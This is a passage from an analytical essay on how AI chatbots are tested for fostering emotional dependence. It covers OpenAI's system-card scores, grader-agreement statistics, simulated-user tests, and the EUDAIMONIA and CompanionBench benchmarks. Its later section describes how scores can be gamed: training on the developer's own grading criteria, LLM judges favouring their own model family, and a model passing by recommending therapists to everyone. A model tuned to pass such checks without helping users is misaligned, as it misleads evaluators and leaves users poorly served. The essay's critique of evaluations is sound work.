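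The result depends heavily on the share of replies that clinicians are assumed to reject. If each clinician rejected only one reply in five, two of them would agree by chance 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and the same agreement percentages would give a kappa of only 0.09 to 0.28. OpenAI describes the clinicians' reliability as "fair". By a common convention, "fair" means a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40, which would suggest that one verdict was somewhat more common than the other, but the company may have used the word loosely.

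If two clinicians disagree on about a quarter of hard replies, they can't both approve of 97% of them. A score of 97% means only that one automatic grader judged that share of the replies to fit the policy.

Disagreement can also make a real improvement look smaller. If each clinician misjudged 15% of replies at random, two clinicians would agree on about 75% of them. If the true share of bad replies then fell from 50% to 10%, the clinicians would report a fall from 50% to 22%, which is a cut of 56% instead of 80%. Random error could therefore explain part of the gap between the clinicians' 42% and the other two figures.

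But disagreements between graders aren't always mistakes. One psychiatrist may think that a man who prefers chatbots to people should be encouraged to see his friends, while another thinks he would take this as rejection. More careful grading wouldn't settle that. OpenAI has to choose between these views when it writes the policy, and readers can't tell from its compliance rate that it made a choice.

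### Scores from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6 Astra

GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, did slightly worse than the model it replaced. The table compares the scores in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) with those from two weeks earlier.

| Model | Score in October 2025 | Score in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August version | 50.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 Instant, October version | 97.6% | 98.6% |
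| GPT-5.1 Instant | – | 94.5% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | – | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | – | 78.5% |

OpenAI called GPT-5.1 Instant's lower score on emotional reliance a slight regression, though the failure rate nearly quadrupled, from 1.4% to 5.5%. It released the model and said it was investigating. OpenAI had begun measuring emotional reliance before releases, but the document sets no minimum score, so a good result was not clearly required for release.

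The August model's score rose by 18 points in two weeks, although the model had not changed. OpenAI must have changed the conversations, the grader or the policy behind them, and it had warned in October that the tests might change. Scores are therefore comparable only within a single document. Comparing GPT-5.1's 94.5% with the August model's original 50.7% would overstate the progress.

OpenAI also compared the models in A/B tests, in which some users get the new model and others the old one. GPT-5.1 Instant again looked worse than its predecessor, with low statistical confidence. GPT-5.1 Thinking looked better than its own predecessor, with high confidence, although it had scored lower on the hard conversations.

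Live tests involve real users, but they contain few relevant messages. OpenAI estimates that 0.03% of messages show possible heightened attachment, or about 300 in a million. If the model answered 5% of those badly, there would be about 15 bad replies, and the count could easily be 10 or 20 by chance.

#### The change to simulated users

By the summer of 2026 OpenAI had added a test in which the conversation isn't fixed in advance. A simulated user, designed to be realistic but adversarial, responds to what the model writes, so a poor reply early on can lead to worse ones later. The new test judges every reply, rather than only the last one as the older test did, and reports the share that comply. The table gives the emotional-reliance scores from *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for an August update, along with those from a separate test of OpenAI's stricter rules for teenagers.

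| Model | Simulated users | Under-18 test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.7% | – |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 96.5% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 98.8% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 98.9% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 96.1% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 96.5% | 92.7% |

Per-message scores make long conversations look safer than they are. If each reply complies 96.1% of the time and failures are independent, a 20-reply conversation has a 55% chance of containing at least one violation. At 98.9%, the chance is 20%. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures, but a gap of less than three points in the table can still make a large difference for a user who talks for an hour.

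OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol as largely comparable to the June model and found a statistically significant drop only for self-harm. Its live experiments showed no increase in undesirable replies for mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm, and it said it would look into why the two kinds of test gave different results.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes a method that falls between the two. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it, has the new model rewrite the last reply, and labels the result automatically. Using this method, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would violate the mental health policy in about 0.02% of turns, compared with 0.03% for GPT-5.5. The user messages are real, but users wrote them while talking to the old model, so the method can't show how a conversation with the new model would have developed.

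In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance, both with simulated users and under the rules for teenagers. The smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which followed later that month, showed no significant change with simulated users. It is harder to tell whether they now match the June model's 98.9%, because OpenAI warns against comparing scores across documents.

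### Independent benchmarks

OpenAI's scores are based on private conversations and its own policy, so they can't show whether ChatGPT handles reliance better than Claude or Grok. Outside researchers have built public tests, called benchmarks, to evaluate models from several companies using the same messages.

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025), an early test, used 368 prompts covering 31 behaviours that users show towards AI companions. It sorted the replies into those that reinforced companionship, those that maintained a boundary and neutral ones. Reinforcing replies were much more common in all four models tested (Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4). Newer models have since replaced these, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

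#### EUDAIMONIA

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest current comparison, covering 26 models from six companies. The researchers started with a code of conduct that they wrote after consulting psychologists and trust-and-safety practitioners. Under the code, a chatbot should not, among other things, flatter, claim feelings, present itself to someone in distress as a replacement for human company, or use hooks to prolong a conversation.

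They then searched WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, for opening messages that had led to violations. They kept 322 unchanged and added 647 others that language models had rewritten to make violations more likely. Three older models answered every message. Each rule that at least one of them broke became a check for that message, giving 3,147 checks in all. A newer model's violation rate is the share of these checks that it fails.

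| Model | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Grok-4.7 | 13.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 34% |
| Grok-3 | 67.3% |

(The Gemini figure combines its separate rates for original and rewritten messages.)

The rates are high partly by design, because every check is one that an earlier model failed. They are more useful for comparing models. Grok went from the worst result to the best in 19 months, which shows that a company can improve quickly. General ability doesn't guarantee a low rate, since Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both beat Grok-4.7 on a broad index of capability but had higher rates. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 more time to reason didn't change its rate.

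Grok's lead is weaker evidence about reliance because the total includes rules against sounding too casual or saying "we" about humanity, which have little to do with whether someone gives up their friends. Huang and colleagues also say that a violation marks behaviour linked to risk, not demonstrated harm. The 26 models broke the rule against replacing human relationships in 63% of its checks, making it one of the two rules broken most often. An auditor concerned with dependence should look at each model's figure for that rule before its total. The benchmark also tested Grok-4.7 itself, not the companion characters that xAI has offered on Grok, whose instructions could make the model break the rules much more often.

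A second set contains 229 conversations of two to five turns in which the first reply broke no rules but a later one did. Grok-4.7 still did best, failing 20.1% of checks, and GPT-6 Astra came second with 24.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from sixth place on the opening messages to fourteenth, mainly because it flattered users and imitated casual human speech far more as conversations continued.

#### CompanionBench

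*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026), the newest benchmark, tests chatbots in 20-turn conversations with a simulated user trained on real people's messages. The simulated user plays characters who each have secrets to reveal in stages. Characters open up when the chatbot shows that it has understood them, and withdraw when it judges, lectures or rushes them. In one example, a woman admits that she is terrified of her coming marriage. A reply that calls her "sweetheart" and says her fear is normal sounds warm, but she withdraws because she dreads being told that she is overthinking.

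AI models from three companies scored 28 chatbots in Chinese and English on ten abilities, including calibrated challenge, which means disagreeing with users when they need it. Chatbots built for role-play ranked near the bottom. The most common failure was warmth without real support.

This benchmark tests for good companionship, and a good companion may be easier to depend on. A chatbot does well partly by leading the user to confide things she has told nobody else, which could start either healthy reliance or the exclusivity that OpenAI wants to prevent. The benchmark also rewards comforting a distressed user, but under EUDAIMONIA's rule on relationships, a chatbot commits a violation if it presents itself as a source of comfort. The same reply could therefore pass one test and fail the other, so a developer has to decide what behavior it wants before either score is useful.

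### Ways to pass without helping the user

A twenty-turn test still covers only one evening of use. Vecchione and colleagues argue that safety frameworks built on turn-by-turn checks suit acute harm but largely miss reliance that deepens over weeks of repeated use. A developer could extend the test by running a simulated user through 60 evenings with the memory feature on. A grader would read the whole sequence and check, for example, whether the model's replies reflected that the user had stopped mentioning her sister. This would test the model much better, but it couldn't measure dependence because a simulated user has no real relationships to lose.

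Simulated users are also least reliable at imitating people who confide deeply, the behaviour that matters most for this test. In the real conversations that Liu and colleagues used for training, only 2.28% of turns showed someone confiding deeply after good replies from a chatbot. They had to fill the gap with artificial conversations, so their simulator's most intimate behaviour is based partly on text generated by a language model.

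Using language models as graders raises a similar problem, because they tend to give higher grades to replies from their own model family. The main judge in EUDAIMONIA, Claude Opus 4.6, also graded its own replies. Huang and colleagues repeated the grading with judges from OpenAI and Google and got almost the same ranking, with a correlation of at least 0.96 (1 would mean an identical order). This largely rules out favouritism as an explanation for which model came first. But the judges could still share a bias, since they learned from similar text. For example, they might all approve a polished paragraph that a lonely 16-year-old would find patronizing. People, preferably including some who have relied on chatbots themselves, could check for this by grading a sample of the replies that the judges passed.

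OpenAI writes the policy, chooses the conversations, supplies the grader and decides whether a drop in the score matters. It has published drops that it could have left out, but a developer that trains a model on its own grading criteria will score well even if the criteria are poor. Testing on conversations the developer has never seen partly solves this problem. Huang and colleagues published their opening messages in May 2026 but kept the longer conversations private. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra were released later and took the top two places on both sets, so they probably hadn't just learned the published messages.

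Even a secret test would reward the wrong replies if its policy were wrong. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi, writing about an earlier OpenAI model, complained that the company's mental health measures record only whether the model violated the policy, when the reply's effect on the user, helpful or harmful, matters most. For example, if graders pass any reply that mentions friends or a therapist, a developer that trains for a high score will get a model that mentions them to every user, every time. The compliance rate would rise, but none of the scores above would show whether users found the replies cold, because nobody asked the users.

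OpenAI's Astra document plots how safely each model handles harmful requests against how helpful it remains with legitimate ones, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. A reliance test could use the same design. Half of the conversations would come from people like the student who dropped her friends, where the model should bring up other people. The rest would come from people like the widower, where the model should just talk about his late wife. A model that recommended a therapist to everyone would fail nearly all of the second half, even if it passed most of the first.
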